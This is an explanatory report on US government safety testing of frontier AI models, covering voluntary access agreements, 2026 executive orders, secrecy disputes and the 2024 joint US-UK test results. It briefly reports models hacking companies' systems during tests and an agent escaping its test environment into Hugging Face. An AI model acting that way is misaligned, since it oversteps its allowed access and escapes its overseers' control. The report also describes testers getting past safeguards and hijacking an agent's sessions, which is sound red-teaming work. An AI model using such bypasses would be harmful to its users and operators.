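Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, under which the institute was to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would research together how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

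Access before release matters because the company can still retrain the model, add safeguards or postpone the release. Access after release is also useful, since users often get around safeguards in ways that testers missed, and companies keep updating their models.

NIST did not publish the memoranda. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The public had only a short announcement, which left out most of the details needed to judge how strong the agreements were.

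| Subject | What NIST announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Major new models" | What makes a model major, and who decides |
| Timing | Before and after public release | How long before |
| Form of access | Nothing | Whether testers could use versions without safeguards |
| Research | Joint work on testing and on reducing risks | Who could publish the results |
| Feedback | Suggestions from the US institute, working with the British one | Whether a company had to respond |
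| Duration | Nothing | When the agreements expired and how a party could leave |

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, because competitors would like to know when OpenAI planned to hand over its next model and how the institute would protect it. But a clause on who may publish test results is hardly a trade secret, and NIST could have released the memoranda with the sensitive parts removed.

### What the government could not demand

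NIST's press release mentioned no enforceable right of access for the institute and no power to delay or block the release of a model. It also mentioned no duty on the companies to fix the problems that testers found or to tell the public about them. The private texts could still contain such terms, but their absence from the press release makes that unlikely, especially since memoranda of this kind are usually not binding and neither Congress nor the 2023 order had given the institute any power over developers.

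Suppose the testers found, two weeks before a launch, that a model gave real help with cyberattacks. They could warn the company and perhaps other parts of the government, but the company would decide whether to delay the release. It might well wait, to protect its reputation or its relations with Washington. If it disagreed with the testers, it could also release the model on schedule, and the public might never hear of the dispute.

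The companies probably also had considerable control over what the institute saw. NIST tied access to "public release", so the institute might never have seen a model that a company used only internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that critics have called such internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. BIS's rule would have covered these models, because it applied to training runs whether or not the company meant to release the model.

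### The agreements of May 2026

The agreements continued after Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Trump's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

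NIST gave more detail about how the testing worked than it had in 2024. Developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse a dangerous request, and testers can learn about the safeguards from that refusal but not what the model could do without them.

The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, where testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods. Evaluators from other parts of the government could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gave regular feedback.

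The stated purpose had also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote mainly about safety. In 2026 it emphasised national security and the government's understanding of international competition in AI, and it did not mention the British institute.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Some were of leading models that companies had not yet released. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, or how often a company changed a model as a result.

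### The executive order of June 2026

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, so they could fix their software first. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Trump's next order on AI to this announcement.

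Some officials wanted to go further than voluntary testing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May instead offered voluntary access, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China.

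He signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
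2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Congress could still create such a requirement by statute.

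The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut from 90 days a minor win for technology companies in an order that was otherwise much the same as the drafts.

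The order counts the 30-day window back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, though many summaries describe it as 30 days before release. If a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could get access on 1 September, three months before the public. Under the draft, access could have started on 3 July. The text is unclear about when the 30 days would begin if a company releases a model to the public without a partner stage.

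Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days, or none, would still comply with the order. NIST had never published how much notice the companies gave the institute, so it is hard to tell whether the order offered more time than the institute already had.

In other respects the order was narrower than the agreements. Its tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, and NIST has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. The order does not mention CAISI. The agreements remained in place alongside the order, and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the institute's latest name, still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the institute's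 tasks. The tasks also include unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice. The five developers with agreements were already giving the government models to test, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Anthropic also already had a trusted-partner programme for Mythos, and OpenAI had one for its own cyber model. CSIS seems right about those companies, but the order offered more to a developer that had no agreement and wanted to know whether its next model would worry the government.

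### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to turn this outline into a working framework. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and that officials were discussing next steps with industry (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

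The subject had become more urgent. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

White House staff went over the framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Under the June order, the tests and the threshold for a covered model were classified, but the framework as a whole was not. An official said the government need not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it is unclassified.

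The known details of the framework come from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told her that neither condition had a clear definition. Officials from several agencies would review the models. They wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible, and would keep them in high-security environments and log all access. The developer's employees would reportedly have limited access to a model during the review.

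An early version of a model can differ a lot from the one the public will use, so it helps to test a nearly finished one. But testing that late leaves little time to act on the results. Within 30 days, a company can add a filter or restrict who gets a model, but it may not be able to retrain a very large model and test it again. Under the 90-day draft, it might have had time to do so.

If the restriction on employees required a company to limit its own use of a model during the review, the framework would cover internal use, which the 2024 announcement did not mention. It would also make volunteering less attractive, since AI companies use their newest models in their own research.

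Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Early testing would arguably be most valuable for these, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Nolan points out that the framework also excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, although their developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway. Some American companies that release open weights feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

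Because the framework was secret, companies that had not attended the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. It was likely to resemble the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Cato Institute (2026), the libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, also called for publication, saying that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

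The government has a reasonable case for hiding the tests, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on questions they had seen. That risk does not explain why it would hide the definition of a covered model's other features, the list of reviewing agencies or the rules on confidentiality.

The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework by early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it, and Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers a month later (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September over the group's request for documents, but then declined to produce the key ones (The Information,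 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### The dispute over British access

In 2024 the American and British institutes planned to advise the companies together. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a simpler justification, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

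The security argument has some force. A model that finds unknown software flaws endangers every system that has not yet been repaired, and each additional organisation with early access could leak the model or the flaws it finds. But British testers may notice problems that American ones miss, and if they have to wait their turn, they may get only the last few days before release, or no time at all.

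The companies did not resist. Anthropic limited the British institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026), so the company may also have had its own reasons.

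The White House dropped the request. On 11 October, little more than two weeks after the first reports of it, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The reversal did not oblige the companies to give the British institute anything.

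### The accord of September 2026

During the British dispute, Trump published another set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Microsoft did not sign, although it had a testing agreement. NIST had not named two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, as testing partners in May.

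The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

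An external auditor could check things that a government tester with a month's access would probably miss, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures. But the company hires the auditor, and the commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the audit. The administration's AI task force took a firmer tone on 9 October, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Those reports would cover a small part of what BIS had wanted to collect in 2024.

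### Whether voluntary access was worth having

The best argument for the original agreements is that the government could have them immediately, without waiting for Congress or for BIS's rule. The institute signed them in August 2024, ten months after the Commerce Department announced its creation. If the companies had not granted access voluntarily, the institute would realistically have had none at that time.

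A second advantage is that companies have trusted the institute with models whose safeguards had been removed. They might have been much slower to hand these over to a regulator that could fine them or block a launch. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented the agreements as the beginning of a technical collaboration, and NIST expected "exploratory research". This was a sensible description of testing in 2024, because a law that required models to pass a safety test would have needed a reliable test, and the institute was still working out how to build one. Chris Fall, the director in May 2026, made a similar case for the newer agreements, saying they helped CAISI expand its independent measurement of AI.

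The need to learn is a less convincing reason to keep access voluntary indefinitely. After more than 40 evaluations, the government presumably knew much more about which tests were useful. It could have started requiring some of them if Congress had given it the power.

Critics of voluntary testing mostly made their case in response to the June 2026 order, but it also applies to the agreements. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". On this view, voluntary access works while a company has little to lose but may fail when a bad result would delay an important product. Counting completed evaluations cannot resolve this objection, because the count excludes any model that a company chose not to submit. Anthropic's decisions about the British institute show that even a company with a history of cooperation may withhold a model.

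Some defenders of voluntary measures accept that they are incomplete. BGR called the order's framework "a workable starting point". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers as a positive step in many ways, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

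Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had almost the opposite worry from Sanders. He called the order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and later described the unpublished framework as a "de facto licensing regime". Cooksey reported a similar fear in the industry that a voluntary system would become mandatory. This could happen without any new law if large customers began to treat a government review as a mark of approval, because a developer might then be unable to skip it.

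The British episode gives Thierer's argument some support, because two of the largest AI companies went along with what was only a request from the White House. Companies that depend on the government for contracts, export permissions and goodwill may find such requests hard to refuse. The episode also fits Sanders's complaint, because the public had no legal means of making the companies share their models with anyone. An informal system can put pressure on companies while giving the public very little assurance, and secrecy makes both problems worse.

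By November 2026 the White House had asked officials at the institute to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). A company might hesitate to hand an unprotected model to testers who answer to political staff, and outsiders might doubt a favourable result. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted to put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian agency whose work people could see and question.

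## What the government's testers did with early access

The American and British institutes published their first two joint test reports in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show what testers could learn from a short period of early access.

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, two days before Biden signed NSM-25, which ordered further tests of AI models. The institutes reported their findings four weeks later, on 19 November, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gave the results 13 days later. Both companies heard the findings before release and could have acted on them, but the public could read them only after the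 models were on sale.

In their full technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had a "limited period of access" but did not say how many days. NIST announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, so if access began after that, the testers had less than eight weeks.

### How the tests worked

The testers examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

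Some tests were simple sets of questions. In others the model worked as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to complete a task in several steps:

1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its work so far.
2. The model replied with a command, such as an instruction to run a program.
3. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record.
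4. The cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

In the American hacking tests of o1, the model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and passed the challenge if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is sensible because a real attacker can also keep trying and can usually tell when an attack has worked.

The testers spent much of their effort making sure that a low score reflected the model's limits rather than a flaw in the test. They first ran a practice set of tasks, read through the results and corrected any prompts or software that were limiting the model's performance. This was harder with o1, because the early version they received often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software and ran the full set of tests, but some problems remained, so they made further fixes and ran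 everything again.

### What the two models could do

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with three models that were already public (the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early release of o1). They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Claude. These comparisons help in judging risk because a new model that is no better at hacking than existing ones gives attackers little they did not already have.

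| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

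The American hacking challenges came from four professional-level competitions in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The organisers had recorded how long the first human team to solve each challenge took, and the times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The hardest challenge that any of the five models solved had taken the first team 75 minutes.

The British hacking tests used 47 tasks, 32 of them written privately so that the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. Expert reviewers graded each task by the skill it needed, with "apprentice" meaning one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. On easier tasks, suited to someone like a software engineer with no security training, o1 scored 79% and the upgraded Claude scored 90%.

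In the machine-learning tests, a score of 0% meant that the model being tested had not improved another AI model, and 100% meant that it had matched the best improvement by humans.

In biology, the American institute used multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as reading tables in scientific papers or interpreting DNA sequences. It avoided textbook questions because models already answered many of those about as well as experts. Without tools, Claude scored well below PhD-level biologists in every category except the one on tables. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the biologists on DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's scores, most of all on sequences. Testing the model alone would therefore have underestimated what a user with ordinary research software could do. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

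The American testers used publicly known methods to get past Claude's safeguards, and the model answered harmful requests in most cases. The British testers, who also used methods of their own, routinely got the same result. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses at the time. The institutes pointed out that a developer may have further protections outside the model, so these results were not enough to determine how dangerous Claude was.

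### How much the scores could prove

Most of the differences between models were too small to rank them. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 scored 45% on the American hacking challenges, with a standard error of eight percentage points, about as large as its lead over the next model. The lead was probably more reliable than that suggests, because o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. It solved one of the three on all ten attempts, another on three attempts and the last on one.

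The British comparison is weaker. There were only 13 apprentice-level tasks, so the ten-point gap between o1 and Claude amounts to little more than one task. The technical report also gives two different scores for o1, 46% in its summary and 36% in its results section. NIST's web page gives 36%.

The upgraded Claude appeared in both reports, so its scores can be used to check the tests. At apprentice level it scored 36% in November and 46% in December. On improving machine-learning models it scored 57% in November, but the best comparison model in December scored 49%. Unless the testers left Claude out of that comparison, its score fell by at least eight points in a month. The most likely explanation is that the testers changed their software or the set-up of the tasks, and they warned that results were sensitive to such choices. A change of eight or ten points for the same model is about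 as large as most of the gaps between models in the table.

The testers expected their results to understate what the models could do. They spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person, and members of the public would have far longer to find better ways of using the models. The problems with the early version of o1 probably also lowered its scores. The comparison in the Claude report, however, favored the two Claude models, because the testers had tuned their software mainly for them. They accepted this bias because they wanted a cautious estimate of whether the new model was much more dangerous than those already available.

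The tests barely covered some kinds of danger. Most of the British hacking tasks required only the two lowest levels of skill, two required an expert, and none required the skill of a state's hackers. No automated tests covered knowledge about critical infrastructure or tricking people into giving up access. The results could therefore show whether a model might help a beginner, but not how much it would help a skilled group. Multiple-choice questions in biology are similarly limited because they cannot show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

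Both technical reports included a disclaimer that the results should not be taken as an indication of whether a model was safe to release. The disclaimer was fair, because the testers had little time and ran a narrow range of tests. It also meant a company could release a model without contradicting the testers.

These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. When o1 came out, it ranked first among the 86 models Epoch AI tracked, but by about the middle of 2026 it was 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o1*. It scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 55% for the best model. In hacking, the models of 2024 failed every challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes, but by April 2026 Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in real software.

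### What the companies changed

There is no public sign that the first two tests changed either model or its release date. NIST said in its summaries that the companies received the findings before release, but did not mention anything they did in response. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reported that the joint testing had taken place. OpenAI also mentioned the institutes' tests in its system card for o1, which describes the model's safety testing, but left out the results.

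The companies may have made small changes without announcing them, but Anthropic released Claude even though both institutes had found ways around its safeguards. Customers could already use other models with the same problem, so delaying Claude would have done little to reduce the risk.

Much better evidence of an effect came on 12 September 2025, when both companies described weaknesses that the government testers had found and said what they had done about them.

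OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the American testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were harmless because of OpenAI's other protections, but after more work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

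CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand how the system worked, but the clearest American success came when they tested the product after its release. That success depended on experts in ordinary computer security working with experts in AI, because the attack combined ordinary security weaknesses with weaknesses in the AI.

The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and the staff would try again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led it to change the product or how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain parts of the systems that detect dangerous requests. By the end, the British testers thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Getting past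 them had required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters it uses to detect attempts to get around its safeguards, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually and redesigned the safeguards after one finding showed a more general problem. The company credited most of this work to "government red-teamers", so it is hard to tell how much of it the US institute did.

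All of this comes from organisations with an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' own posts about the security improvements, as did UK AISI. Still, companies do not usually like to admit that an attacker could have taken over their customers' accounts, and the posts are specific about what was wrong and how the companies fixed it. This makes them fairly strong evidence that the testing improved the companies' safeguards. Neither company mentioned a delay, so the posts are no evidence that the testing affected a release date.

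The companies also agreed that the later work achieved more because the testers returned to the same systems for months in 2025 and got to know them, whereas the 2024 tests were single exercises before a launch. OpenAI and the British institute met roughly once a week, and Anthropic was in touch with its testers every day during critical periods. Both companies also provided versions of their models without the usual safeguards, along with details of how those safeguards worked. This access let the testers find flaws much sooner, but a real attacker would not have it, so some of the flaws would have been difficult to exploit.

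### The end of public reports

In June 2026, when the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributed this to several people familiar with the matter. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

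There is good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can do in biology or hacking may help an attacker. This could be why the British institute held back its biology findings in 2024. But the early reports showed that testers could leave out dangerous details and still publish scores, methods and limitations. Without this information, outsiders could not have noticed that Claude's scores shifted between November and December, or that the British tests contained almost nothing at expert level.

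If the reports do not resume, the public will have to rely on the companies to learn what the government finds. The companies described some findings in September 2025, but they chose which ones to describe and did so after making fixes. A company has less reason to publicise a serious problem it has decided not to fix.

### Money, staff and borrowed experts

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Anthropic spent more than $10 million on training Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely want better funding for the officials who examine their products, but these officials cannot penalise OpenAI and have found flaws that it wanted to fix.

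The small budget helps explain why the American institute depended on others from the start. For the o1 tests, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts. They advised on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might be able to do in a real operation. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied experts for the biology tests. An automated score does not measure whether solving a competition puzzle brings someone closer to breaking into a power company, and few people outside these agencies are well placed to judge.

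The British institute also did much of the work. It ran three of the five sets of tests in the table above, and in 2025 it did all the biological misuse work that OpenAI described. If Britain lost its early access, as nearly happened in September 2026, the American centre would have to do much more of this testing itself or go without it.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, and Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reports that the post was still vacant in November. Other staff have left too. Losing staff could be particularly damaging because the programme's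 best results came from testers who knew the companies' systems well.

### Two new names

The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). By October 2026 its name was CAISSI, where the last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence". Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" early that month, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

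The first renaming removed the word "safety" from the centre's name, but much of its work continued. In the summer of 2025 it was still looking for ways someone could misuse or attack the two companies' products, and still working with the British. It described this as protecting American companies from security risks, a purpose the new administration supported. The changes of 2026 affected the centre more, because they concerned who could read its findings and who gave its staff instructions.

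### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which drew on an article in The Information.

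On 8 November, the Associated Press revealed the request that staff report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. Neither described a case in which the White House had changed a test result.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy on such powerful technology. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs.

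The centre was never legally independent, since it has no statute of its own and its directors have always worked under political appointees. Companies do not pay for its tests, which gives it an advantage over an auditor hired by a developer. It relied mostly on custom to protect its findings from political pressure, including NIST's practice of publishing its methods and results. Once the centre stopped publishing, outsiders could no longer tell whether someone had softened a finding.

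A White House official gave The Information a practical reason for the change, saying that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. That could help if testers discovered a week before a model's launch that it was dangerous, because the people who can call the company's chief executive or warn other agencies would need to know quickly. But the testers could send those people the results without also taking instructions from them.

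When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions. It replied in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The White House did not say who may change a finding or whether the centre will publish again. Cairncross's office also refused to give Protect Democracy the key documents on the testing framework, according to The Information.

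The same concern applies to the classified tests under Trump's order of June 2026, in which the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside that process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities, and they depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI developers. They could therefore resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from the government.

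## The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

The AI Safety Institute had no role in presidential policy when it began testing models. Biden gave it one on 24 October 2024, when he signed NSM-25, the memorandum that the 2023 order had called for. A senior official described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with one that does not mention the institute.

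NSM-25 is nearly 40 pages long and has a classified annex. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, reported that the memorandum gives federal agencies more than 80 compulsory tasks. It gives none to private companies. One subsection, 3.3, covers the testing of new models, and much of the rest concerns the government's own use of AI.

### Three aims

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI, with safeguards, in its security agencies; and to work with allies and partners to build an international framework for governing AI.

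The 2023 order covered AI of all kinds, but the memorandum was mainly about frontier models. It defined these as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition has no compute threshold, so it doesn't need revising as the technology advances, though it is vague about how near the cutting edge a model must be. That vagueness would have been a serious flaw in the reporting rule, but the memorandum's testing was voluntary, so no company could break the law by misreading the definition.

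### How section 3.3 divided the testing

Section 3.3 made AISI the government's main contact for private AI developers on safety testing before and after a model's public release. This suited developers, who might otherwise have received requests for the same model from several agencies. In early 2025, some companies urged the new administration to keep the institute, and others suggested making it a "front door" to the government, according to WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025).

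Biden split the testing among three bodies:

- AISI would lead unclassified tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, it would also look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.
- The NSA would run classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks.
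- The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

The memorandum does not explain this division, but the main reason is probably secrecy. A serious test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires questions and answers that are secret by law, and the Energy Department already handles such material.

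Classified tests of whether AI models could help make biological or chemical weapons were less advanced. Biden asked AISI and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security for a roadmap for these tests. Among other things, it had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development, since checking whether a model can help design a pathogen may involve some of the same work as designing one.

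AISI's most specific task was to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days. The testers had to assess whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

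AISI could add other risks. Because the memorandum included autonomous malicious behaviour, the testers had to consider what a model might do by itself, as well as what a criminal or a foreign state might do with it.

The task was "subject to private sector cooperation", so AISI could arguably have complied by asking two companies, even if both refused. If the tests went ahead, AISI had to send its findings, with any suggested fixes, to the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies as appropriate. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would warn the developer, but no agency gained the power to hold back a release.

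Biden could be firmer with his own agencies. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. AISI had to report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether the models had needed fixes, whether those fixes worked and whether the tests themselves were good enough. The shifts in Claude's scores between AISI's first two reports soon gave reason to ask that last question.

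The Energy Department had to write a similar annual report on nuclear and radiological risks. It also had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It would test models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might make them more capable. Someone who stole a model's weights could make the same kind of changes.

AISI's last main task was to issue guidance for developers, also within 180 days. The guidance had to cover how to measure dangerous abilities, prevent misuse, check that safeguards work and manage risk from before development until after release. Biden also wanted it to cover harassment and impersonation. In addition, AISI had to develop or recommend ways to measure general ability in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

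### Deadlines under another president

Biden set the deadlines in days from his signature, which give the following dates.

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
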